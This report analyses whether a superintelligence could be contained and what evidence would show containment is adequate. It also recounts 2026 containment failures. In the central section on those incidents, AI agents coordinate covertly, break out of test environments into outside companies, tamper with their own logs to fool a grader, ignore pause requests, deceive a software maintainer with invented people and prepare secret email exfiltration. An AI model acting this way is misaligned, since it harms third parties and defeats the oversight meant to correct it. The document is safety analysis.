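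OpenAI's own ratings suggest the same. In September 2026, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the top level for cyber risk in its safety framework. Only about seven months earlier, it had treated a model as "High", the level below, for the first time, and it did so as a precaution. Two ratings can't show how much the models improved, but OpenAI had commercial reasons to avoid a rating that would restrict the use of its flagship model.

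The premise is well supported for ordinary software, which is large and full of mistakes. But a more capable system can exploit only the flaws that exist, so it wouldn't necessarily get through every barrier. No chess player, however strong, can move a bishop from a white square to a black one. Similarly, a superintelligence can't get a sixth kind of request through an interface that actually accepts only five, so a correct narrow interface doesn't get weaker as the system gets more capable.

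But the premise still holds for the chips, cables and people that a proof of the interface doesn't cover. A weak system finds none of their flaws, a better one finds a few, and a superintelligence might find them all. Once a system has found every flaw, more intelligence makes no difference. Removing flaws beforehand is therefore the only defence that doesn't depend on guessing how clever the system is.

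Defenders can also use AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2026), severe critics of the AI companies, describe Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026 as an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis after the company found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre also expected AI tools to help people govern more powerful AI. Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious. They note that defenders may use AI to find vulnerabilities and watch networks, but that automated attacks and responses may also leave them less time to understand an incident. They conclude that the balance depends on both sides' abilities and on how the systems are built.

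The builders of a container have some advantages. They can search for flaws before they switch the system on, with full access to the designs, and they can remove any feature they don't trust. But they have to find every serious flaw, because the system could escape through a single one they missed. Suppose a container has 20 such flaws, and the builders search with an AI that has an independent 95% chance of finding each. The chance that it finds all 20 is only about 36%. If the container were simple enough to have just two flaws, the chance would be about 90%, so simplifying the design may help more than improving the search.

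Defenders can use AI to look for flaws in the containment, but this works best while the contained system is no more capable than the systems they already trust, and least well when it is a superintelligence. If the contained system is the most capable in the world, any other AI they use will be weaker and may overlook flaws that it would find. If they use a copy of the contained system, they are asking it to report flaws that it could later use, and they can't assume that it will report them all.

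### Persuading people

Flawless software would not protect the person who reads the system's answers. The best evidence on this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters.

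The human experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised live for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000, but the AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. In the last experiment, the AI systems were also more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

Persuading someone to donate to a children's charity is much easier than persuading a trained guard to break a rule whose purpose the guard understands, so the experiments don't show that current AI could persuade its keepers to release it. But the systems tested were far from superintelligent and already had a large advantage over professionals. Training the staff may therefore not be enough against a much more persuasive system.

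Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI systems' advantage came mainly from their ability to produce more information quickly. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This is unusually direct evidence that restricting a system's output can reduce its influence over people.

But the restriction only brought the AI down to the level of very persuasive humans, and a superintelligence might need fewer words to persuade people. An operator could restrict the system further, to fixed forms or yes-or-no answers, which leave it almost no room to argue.

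People outside the building could matter to containment as much as the staff. In a November 2026 lecture, Christiano warned that an AI trying to undermine human control could "recruit human allies" or play people with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government then took drastic action to shut the AI down, the public might not know whether the AI was causing the trouble or the government was abusing it.

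A system that returns only proofs for automatic checking couldn't reach these people. But a public-interest tool that advised millions of citizens would speak to them every day, and many of them might come to trust it more than they trusted its operators. The premise about persuasion therefore largely fails for a system that can't write freely to people. It holds for any system that can, and becomes more serious as the audience grows.

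### Adding more layers

Engineers seldom trust one barrier, so a natural response is to use several. Suppose a dangerous request has to get past a program, a human reviewer and an automatic monitor, each of which fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three would fail together one time in a million (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100), so fairly weak barriers would combine into a very strong defence.

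The calculation holds only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose one dangerous request in 1,000 has some feature that defeats all three barriers, for example because the reviewer and the monitor both rely on the same misleading description. The barriers then fail together on at least one in 1,000 dangerous requests, which is 1,000 times the rate the calculation gives. Testing the barriers one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each could still pass its own test with a 1% failure rate.

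Layers of containment are much less likely to fail independently when the same intelligent system produces every request than when parts wear out by chance, because the system may learn what the layers have in common and design a request to exploit it. Greater capability could therefore weaken the layers and also make them more likely to fail together.

A system's capability has a large effect on the combined failure rate even if the barriers still fail independently. If a better system raised the failure rate of each of three barriers from one in 100 to one in ten, the chance of all three failing would rise 1,000-fold, from one in a million to one in 1,000. An operator who watched only one barrier would see a tenfold increase and might badly underestimate the change.

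The layers would be more independent if they worked in different ways. A physical limit on message size shares few weaknesses with a human reviewer, while two monitors built from the same AI model probably share most of theirs. It also helps if one layer doesn't depend on judging the system's intentions. Such layers are still worth having against a superintelligence, but multiplying their failure rates isn't enough to justify the one-in-a-million figure.

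### Gaining more access

The premise about access, unlike the others, describes what people do. A more capable model doesn't get a network connection unless somebody provides one. Sienicki and Sienicki write that an improved model does not automatically acquire broader permissions, and that the same model can have little influence where its permissions are restricted and much more in another setting.

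Yet there will be pressure to widen access. A hospital that receives good advice once a day will want it every minute, and a laboratory will want the system to run experiments without waiting for two signatures. Vinge thought rules strict enough to be safe would produce a clearly inferior machine, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous versions. A good record would also make the restrictions look unnecessary, even if they were the reason for it.

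A more useful system also gets more requests, which raises the risk even if the interface never changes. Suppose a system handles 30 million requests a day, or about 11 billion a year, and its safeguards fail on one request in a billion. They would fail about 11 times a year. If each failure released something that could kill thousands of people, the system would not be safe. Averaging one failure a century would require a failure rate of about one in a trillion requests.

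If a laboratory sent the same system 180 requests a year, with the same failure rate of one in a billion, its chance of a failure in any year would be about one in 5.6 million. The safeguards would be no better, but they would have far fewer chances to fail. This favours using a contained superintelligence for a few valuable questions rather than offering it to everyone as a daily assistant.

Both calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same from request to request. A superintelligence that wanted to cause harm might give ordinary answers for years before giving one that the safeguards can't handle, so a low average failure rate would be weak evidence of safety. Making fewer requests would still help, because the system would have fewer chances to learn how the safeguards respond.

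The premise about access therefore holds as a prediction about how people will behave, not as a consequence of intelligence. An institution could in principle keep the interface narrow and requests few for as long as it chose, but it is much less certain that any institution would do so when the system was in great demand.

### Can control keep up?

Safeguards improve too, so it isn't enough to show that AI is becoming more capable. Sienicki and Sienicki express the comparison as a "capability-control gap":

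G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control(t) is people's ability to evaluate, monitor, limit and interrupt those systems. If C_AI(t) grows faster than C_control(t), the gap between them widens.

The formula is less precise than it looks, as its authors acknowledge. Its two quantities have no common scale, and putting both on a scale from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable. The authors present the formula as a way to ask whether capability is outpacing control, not as evidence that it is.

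Even with a good scale, knowing whether the gap between capability and control was rising or falling would not be enough to tell whether a system was safe. If capability rose from 40 to 60 while control rose from 70 to 75, the gap (capability minus control) would rise from −30 to −15, but control would still be ahead. If capability instead rose from 80 to 85 while control rose from 50 to 60, the gap would fall from 30 to 25, but control would still be inadequate. A single score could also hide a fatal weakness, for instance if excellent network security offset the low marks for staff whom the system could easily persuade.

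Sienicki and Sienicki suggest asking instead whether particular safeguards are adequate for a particular deployment, and checking again whenever the system changes. If a safety review takes six months and AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months still holds, models will be able to complete security tasks about 2.4 times as long by its end. The operators can avoid this problem by not installing a new model until they have reviewed it, although they would then always be running a somewhat outdated one.

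People who expect control to fall behind also have no accepted measurement to rely on. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He says that no quantitative model supports this number and that any such estimate is subjective. His estimate also applies to a race in which few developers would accept the delays that strict containment requires.

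### Control and containment

Aguirre makes the most complete case that control must fail. He defines meaningful human control by five requirements: comprehensibility, goal modification, behavioural boundaries, decision override and emergency shutdown. He then gives three reasons why people could not keep such control over a superintelligence.

First, he argues that control is adversarial, and that people will lose to a faster, more strategic and more capable system regardless of the constraints they start with. Second, he argues that even a perfectly aligned system would think so much faster and more deeply than people that human control would be impossible or meaningless. Third, he expects competition, the economic pressure to delegate and the spread of autonomous systems to undermine any controls people devise.

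These arguments apply unequally to the five requirements, and containment doesn't need all five:

| Requirement | Does containment need it? | Would greater capability weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Not for answers that a program can check | Yes, as the system's reasoning goes beyond what people can follow |
| Goal modification | No | Probably, if the system resists changes to its goals |
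| Behavioural boundaries | Yes | Not at a correct narrow interface, but probably elsewhere |
| Decision override | Yes | Refusing an answer stays easy, but knowing when to refuse gets harder |
| Emergency shutdown | Yes | Not much at a single site, unless the system has persuaded people not to use it or a copy has left |

The adversarial argument is too strong if it means that every initial constraint must eventually fail. Being cleverer helps a system get around a constraint only if it can take useful actions, and a narrow interface removes most of them. But it is a good argument against relying on a monitor or a reviewer to outthink the system, because success then depends on which of them is cleverer.

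Whether the second argument holds depends on the task. A decision to accept a machine-checked proof is meaningful even if nobody understands how the system found it. But if the system recommends an economic policy for reasons that no economist can follow, a minister who signs it has little more than formal control. Vinge was describing this kind of relationship when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He was probably right about a machine that advises on everything, but one that can only submit proofs to a checker could still be a tool in the political sense, however intelligent it was.

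Aguirre accepts that there might in theory be a technical way to build controlled superintelligence, using formally verified systems that people develop with extreme care and make more capable gradually. He thinks this would require almost completely reversing current priorities and practices. On this point he is closer to the defenders of narrow interfaces than his paper's title suggests, because they also need a verified boundary and operators patient enough to keep it narrow.

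## What did the containment failures of 2026 show?

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers from ordinary research systems that developers and outside testers used to train new models and measure their hacking ability. These systems had nothing like the verified boundary that Aguirre thinks a controlled superintelligence would need. The failures are still the best available evidence of how containment works in practice, because the agents were capable and people made the mistakes under normal working conditions.

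### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test had 898 hacking tasks, each of which required an agent to retrieve a hidden answer from a piece of software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, though they could install software through an internal service. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated". The company had switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking so that it could measure the models' full capabilities.

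OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised message board that one agent had created and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

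OpenAI missed several chances to prevent this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. Heavy agent activity then brought down the internal software service on 4 July. The people leading the repair didn't know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They had rebuilt the service by 8 July, and that day agents regained access to the message board and the internet.

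OpenAI first thought that the agents wanted the test's answers. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts and concluded instead that the agents could already produce the answers without solving the tasks. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers, and they tampered with the records of their own actions for the same purpose. They had misjudged the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the answers, so the attack earned them no extra points.

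Some agents read the messages, called the activity unethical in their written reasoning and refused to take part. Another recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, but carried on when a fellow agent posted "GO".

### Tests with an open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which a model had broken into another organisation's systems. The incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). That is about one run in 23,500.

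The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic disclosed that the instructions had described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access, though the connection was open. A later search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four incidents, all in tests built by one outside firm, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

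The firm, Irregular, also tested a Meta model. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular for giving that model internet access too. The model broke into another company's systems and made changes there. Google also traced its incident to a misconfigured test. Anthropic and Meta have separate models and staff, but their containment failures weren't independent because both companies relied on Irregular.

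The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left the internet open to its agents and switched off the developers' filters, so that the agents would have the means a human attacker would have. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

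In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI's one barrier separated the agents from its other internal systems. No agent tried to break through it, so this was a failure to limit how the agents used their permitted access rather than an escape.

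### From September to November

By late August, OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models and put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested new safeguards. It was also still finding activity it had missed. Tom's Guide reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have bypassed their security or otherwise affected their websites. Some agents had used exposed login details, and some had altered outside websites, for example by turning public wiki pages into message boards.

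Trajectory Labs, a research firm, deliberately gave agents an impossible task, to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and told them never to give up. On 20 October about 40 of the agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark that the problems supposedly came from. They were looking for administrators' passwords and private grading records, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Epoch AI noticed, and Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

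On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI suspects the behaviour was a side effect of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, but it isn't sure.

Two days earlier, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI over at least 80 alleged incidents. OpenAI denied systematically neglecting safety and said every large developer faces these risks, according to Inc. Russia. METR had earlier counted 44 cases of agent misbehaviour across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Neither figure is a count of containment failures, and METR's includes agents that faked results without leaving any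 test environment.

### How long the failures went unnoticed

The three incidents with the fullest public accounts differ in the isolation people intended, but in each one somebody had switched off safeguards and the alarm came late.

| Incident | Isolation intended | Safeguards in use | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | No internet access, and no contact between agents | Hacking filters off, and no monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Hugging Face detected the intrusion. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents got in |
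| Anthropic, from April | No internet access | Hacking filters off | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest incident |
| AISI, July | Internet open, but no access to AISI's other systems | Hacking filters off | AISI's general security monitoring, up to three days after the first action |

None of the alarms came from a monitor built to watch the test as it ran. OpenAI had such monitors for much of its other work, and later found that the current version of them would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

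AISI stopped every run within an hour of its alert, but OpenAI took a day to connect its own alert to the Hugging Face attack. On 17 July, before that alert, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Even a working emergency switch would not have helped OpenAI that day, because nobody there knew there was a reason to use it.

### Was it just poor security?

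A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that the Hugging Face attack can be explained without assuming that machines have a will of their own. Its two writers have spent much of their careers criticising apocalyptic claims about technology, and they say they have no special knowledge of AI. In their account, training had rewarded undetected cheating. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, put them in a poorly secured environment and turned off its standard safeguards. They compare such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits, and see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

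Much of this is right. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software, and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. For Anthropic and Meta, the open connection was plainly a mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes Anthropic's mistake to a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner.

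Poor security explains how the agents reached real companies better than it explains why they attacked them. Claude had at least been told that everything around it was simulated. OpenAI's agents didn't have that excuse, since one of them wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" before continuing. Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation either, because AISI found that some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. Anthropic does not believe that its incidents were "operational issues alone", and OpenAI blamed its models' training as well as its security.

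The comparison with test flights is also too comforting. OpenAI's agents left their first message for one another and first reached the internet in May, during training. Training is a routine step that every new model goes through before release, so a superintelligence would spend its first months in the kind of internal system where these incidents happened, before anyone applied the safeguards of a commercial product.

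### Was it the start of a loss of control?

Paul Christiano gave a much more alarming interpretation in the Hinton Lectures, a series hosted by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, in November 2026. He argued that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, according to the summary in Christiano and Wiblin. The main differences were that the agents didn't see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. By a takeover he means AI systems pursuing their own goals, with people as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. He thinks there is a high risk of this within three years.

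Christiano argues that because developers train models to get high scores, the models learn to cheat, lie and sometimes manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. OpenAI's investigation supports part of this. In a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and training rewarded some of the cheating that resulted. The agents' tampering with their own records is worrying because people rely on such records to find out what a system has done.

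The resemblance to a takeover is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agents in July were trying to get a better test score, not to take control. A large bank robbery also involves getting in, gaining further access and hiding the evidence, but it isn't a coup, because the robbers are after money and not the government. The agents got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI's scorer didn't make.

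AISI's worst case came closer to one of the missing steps. When a human maintainer stood between the agent and its goal, the agent tried to deceive the maintainer. It was trying to solve an assigned exercise, and AISI can't say how far it believed the people were real. But a system that will deceive people who stand in the way of a small goal might do the same for a larger one, so the lack of any ambition to take over is less reassuring.

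According to Hindustan Times, Stuart Russell also calls the July events a "significant loss of control" because the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. This description is fair, since OpenAI couldn't direct those agents for several days, although it began stopping the test runs on the day of its alert. But the events don't show that the next loss of control would be larger or last longer.

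If poor security was the main cause of the incidents, they should become rare once developers apply their safeguards everywhere. If Christiano is right, they should continue despite the fixes and become more serious as models improve. The hundredfold reduction supports the first prediction. But if it applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain, and in July the discoveries of a few agents soon spread to hundreds of others. The failed repair in early July slightly supports the second prediction, because agents got back onto the internet even after OpenAI had tightened its access controls. But OpenAI didn't yet understand the wider problem, so the repair was hardly a fair test of good security.

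### What changes in a purpose-built facility

The test environments of 2026 were inadequate for the most capable models of that year. They failed at several developers and at a government institute, both where testers had left internet access open and where testers had tried to block it.

It is much harder to say how often such environments fail. Models took unsanctioned actions in 8% of AISI's runs, nearly 2,000 times the rate of break-ins that Anthropic found. But the two tests differed in their models, tasks and internet access, and AISI counted failed attempts while Anthropic counted successful intrusions. Some incidents may also remain undiscovered. Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Platformer notes that OpenAI didn't have to publish so much detail, and that the outside researchers had six days to investigate.

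These failures don't show how well a purpose-built, high-security facility would contain an AI, because nobody ran the tests in one. OpenAI's agents could run their own programs, and they could install software through a service shared with other agents that had a route to the internet. A facility that let out only a short form, like the laboratory request described earlier, would offer none of those opportunities, and the agents of 2026 might have been unable to do anything harmful through such a form.

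But those agents were also far from superintelligent. A facility that held all of them could still have flaws that only a much more capable system would find. The record is too pessimistic a guide because the containers were weaker than the ones in question, and too optimistic because the agents were weaker too. The incidents don't show which difference matters more.

The human mistakes would carry over more directly to a purpose-built facility. People at OpenAI saw the warnings and let the tests continue. Anthropic and its partner misunderstood each other about whether a network was connected. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A purpose-built facility would presumably have stricter rules and better-trained staff, but also shifts, suppliers and pressure to produce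 results.

The record therefore casts more doubt on the premise that people will adopt and maintain the right measures than on the premise that such measures exist. OpenAI already had monitoring that would probably have caught the attack in time, but had not switched it on for that test. The pauses that followed are some evidence that people will act, since OpenAI accepted significant costs and delays to its research. But it paused only after its agents had broken into another company, and a first failure involving a superintelligence might leave no opportunity to pause.

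## What evidence would show that containment is adequate?

Operators may get no second chance, so they need convincing evidence that containment is adequate before they switch a superintelligence on. No evidence can show that the risk is zero, because hardware breaks, people make mistakes and every proof depends on assumptions. A more useful standard is that containment is adequate if it keeps expected harm below a limit stated in advance. Operators can calculate expected harm by multiplying the probability of each kind of failure over a fixed period by the harm it would do, then adding the results.

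If nobody states the risk limit first, a developer can call whatever risk remains after its safeguards acceptable. Stelling and colleagues looked for such limits, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm, in the twelve company frameworks and scored every company below 25%. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company must hold back a highly capable model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks.

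### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators of older industries have stated numerical limits for decades:

| Regulator | What it limits | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US and European aviation regulators | Any one kind of system failure that would destroy an airliner | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Severe damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
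| NRC | A large, early release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |
| UK Health and Safety Executive | Risk of death to one person that it regards as broadly acceptable | 1 in a million per year |

Regulators derived the aviation figure from past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and divided the allowance equally among them.

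If a containment failure could kill everyone, neither industry's limits would be strict enough. A chance of 1 in 100,000 a year of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths a year. The British figure may be a better starting point because it limits each person's risk of death. If a failure would kill everyone, that risk equals the probability of failure, so the limit on failure would be one in a million a year. That still amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, and a failure would kill everyone at once and leave no future generations. People could reasonably insist on a stricter limit.

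If the worst credible failure would kill a thousand people, a 1 in 100,000 chance of it each year would mean one expected death per century. Setting a sensible limit on the yearly chance of failure therefore requires judging how bad a failure could be, and experts on superintelligence disagree about that more than about almost anything else.

The nuclear record also gives reason to distrust calculated risks. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five reactor cores, in whole or in part, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one core per 4,000 reactor-years, well above the NRC's limit. The comparison is rough because many of those reactors were old designs outside the NRC's control. But at Fukushima one tsunami disabled most of the backup generators, so an analysis that treated their failures as independent would have greatly understated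 the danger.

### Seven conditions

A contained superintelligence would probably have to meet seven conditions to stay below any strict limit. The list is this report's own synthesis, and no regulator has adopted it as a standard. The last column applies to the frontier systems of late 2026, which are much easier to contain than a superintelligence would be.

| Condition | Evidence that would show it | Current systems |
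|---|---|---|
| 1. Every effect passes through a known boundary | A proof of the interface, and an inspection of the hardware and links before each run | Partly met |
| 2. Something weaker than the system can check its permitted outputs | A checker with its own correctness proof, or independent experiments | Partly met |
| 3. The layers fail independently | Tests that attack all the layers together | Unknown |
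| 4. Failure rate times volume times harm stays below the limit | A published limit, and a source for each number in the calculation | Unknown |
| 5. Detection and shutdown are faster than irreversible harm | Unannounced drills, timed from the first breach | Partly met |
| 6. The limits hold under commercial and military pressure | Costly refusals over many years, and rules that the operator can't waive alone | Unknown |
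| 7. The operators show adequacy again at each rise in capability | A new safety case before each more capable version runs | Partly met |

OpenAI has come closer to the first condition since its agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains frontier models with no live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to get out. But on 20 September, a model in training used a configuration mistake to get limited internet access. The company evidently didn't know its whole boundary, even though the Hugging Face attack two months earlier had given it good reason to check. The boundary is also much larger once staff start using a model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that models used internally can have access to the wider internet, the company's code and its Slack messaging system.

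Machine-checked proofs meet the second condition, but most of what AI agents produce is ordinary text, code and actions. OpenAI relies on monitors to judge these, and the monitors work best when a model writes down its reasoning honestly. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company has found monitoring gets harder as models improve. If that continues, the second condition could become harder for developers to meet just as they need it more.

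One case is encouraging for the third condition. In September the isolation failed but the monitor did not, so those two layers don't always fail together, although a single case can't show how often they would.

For the fourth, the operators need to know the number of requests a year, the failure rate and the deaths per failure, and they need a limit on expected deaths. The laboratory described earlier sends 180 requests a year, and its safeguards fail on one request in a billion. If each failure killed a thousand people, expected deaths would be about 0.0002 a year. If each killed all 8 billion people, expected deaths would be 1,440 a year. The failure rate is the same in both cases, so a developer that publishes only that rate hasn't shown that its containment is adequate.

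### Reacting in time

The fifth condition has better measurements. In August 2026, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something worrying. Staff then had another 30 minutes to show that the alert was a false alarm, or they were expected to pause the activity. The system flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

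OpenAI has since introduced a central switch called Control Room. Before a model produces an answer, the software that runs it sends a request to Control Room, which blocks the request if staff or a monitor has stopped the task. The stop takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks every request until it recovers, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. This rule applied first to research on frontier models, with the rest to follow.

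These times add up to about 19 minutes if the person on call decides at once. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly data can cross the boundary. Over the 10-kilobyte-a-second link discussed earlier, only about 11 megabytes of a one-terabyte model could leave in that time. Over a link that carries a gigabyte a second, the whole model could leave in 17 minutes. A slow link may therefore do more to meet this condition than a better alarm.

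Some harm needs only one message, such as a recipe for a weapon, and even if an alarm goes off, operators can't take back a message that someone has read. They could hold every answer for a day and examine it before release, which would give them time to react, but they might still not recognise the danger. A day's delay also wouldn't work for a system that runs a power grid. For failures that happen faster than people can make decisions, operators would have to rely on automatic circuit breakers of the kind Gruetzemacher recommends.

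### Pressure to loosen the limits

Developers have shown some restraint under commercial pressure. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after the September breach. It also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Anthropic put off training new frontier models for six weeks and, InfoCom reports, said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

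These decisions required sacrifices, but they are weak evidence about a contained superintelligence, whose operators might have to turn down large profits for decades. Sam Altman described the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra as part of the "normal course" of business, since users wouldn't have liked the model. A better test would be a system that customers badly wanted but was only slightly too risky.

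The written rules would not help much in such a case. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also 0%.

Military pressure could be harder to resist. A government at war might order the operators to widen the interface, and they might have no lawful way to refuse. A hardware limit, such as a link that can't carry more data, would at least take time to remove. So a design that is hard to change quickly or secretly is probably more convincing evidence for the sixth condition than a company's promises.

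### Measuring each rise in capability

The seventh condition is part of a proposal that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made in late 2026. They want companies to show that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes a set capability threshold. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would have.

Showing that containment is adequate also requires a good measure of capability. OpenAI suggests starting from perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from letting a model reason step by step. Those gains are large, so a model could become much more dangerous without crossing a perplexity threshold. Outsiders can't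 verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's private code.

Other measures also have problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A developer may also notice late that it has passed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The operators of a superintelligence would therefore want to repeat the safety case at small, fixed intervals during training, regardless of the results of capability tests.

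### Building a safety case

A safety case brings all this evidence together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that engineers have long used safety cases in industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

The case starts with one claim and breaks it down into smaller ones until evidence can support each. For the sealed system that returns only proofs, the main claim might be that a year of operation adds less than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. It could rest on four smaller claims:

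- Nothing leaves the sealed machine except one file.
- The checking machine can't run anything in that file as a program.
- The only thing anyone learns from the file is "accepted" or "rejected".
- No pattern of those verdicts could cause a catastrophe.

An inspection could support the first claim, and a proof could support the second. Assessing the last requires judgement about which theorems people would submit and how they would use the results. Separating the claims lets a critic challenge one at a time and makes a weak one easy to find.

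Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument common in AI safety cases: that the model lacks dangerous abilities (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has them (control), and that the model is unlikely to try to cause harm (alignment). Developers have found inability arguments convenient for weaker models. Nobody could make one for a superintelligence, so the case for containing it would have to rely on control, unless the operators also had good evidence about its goals.

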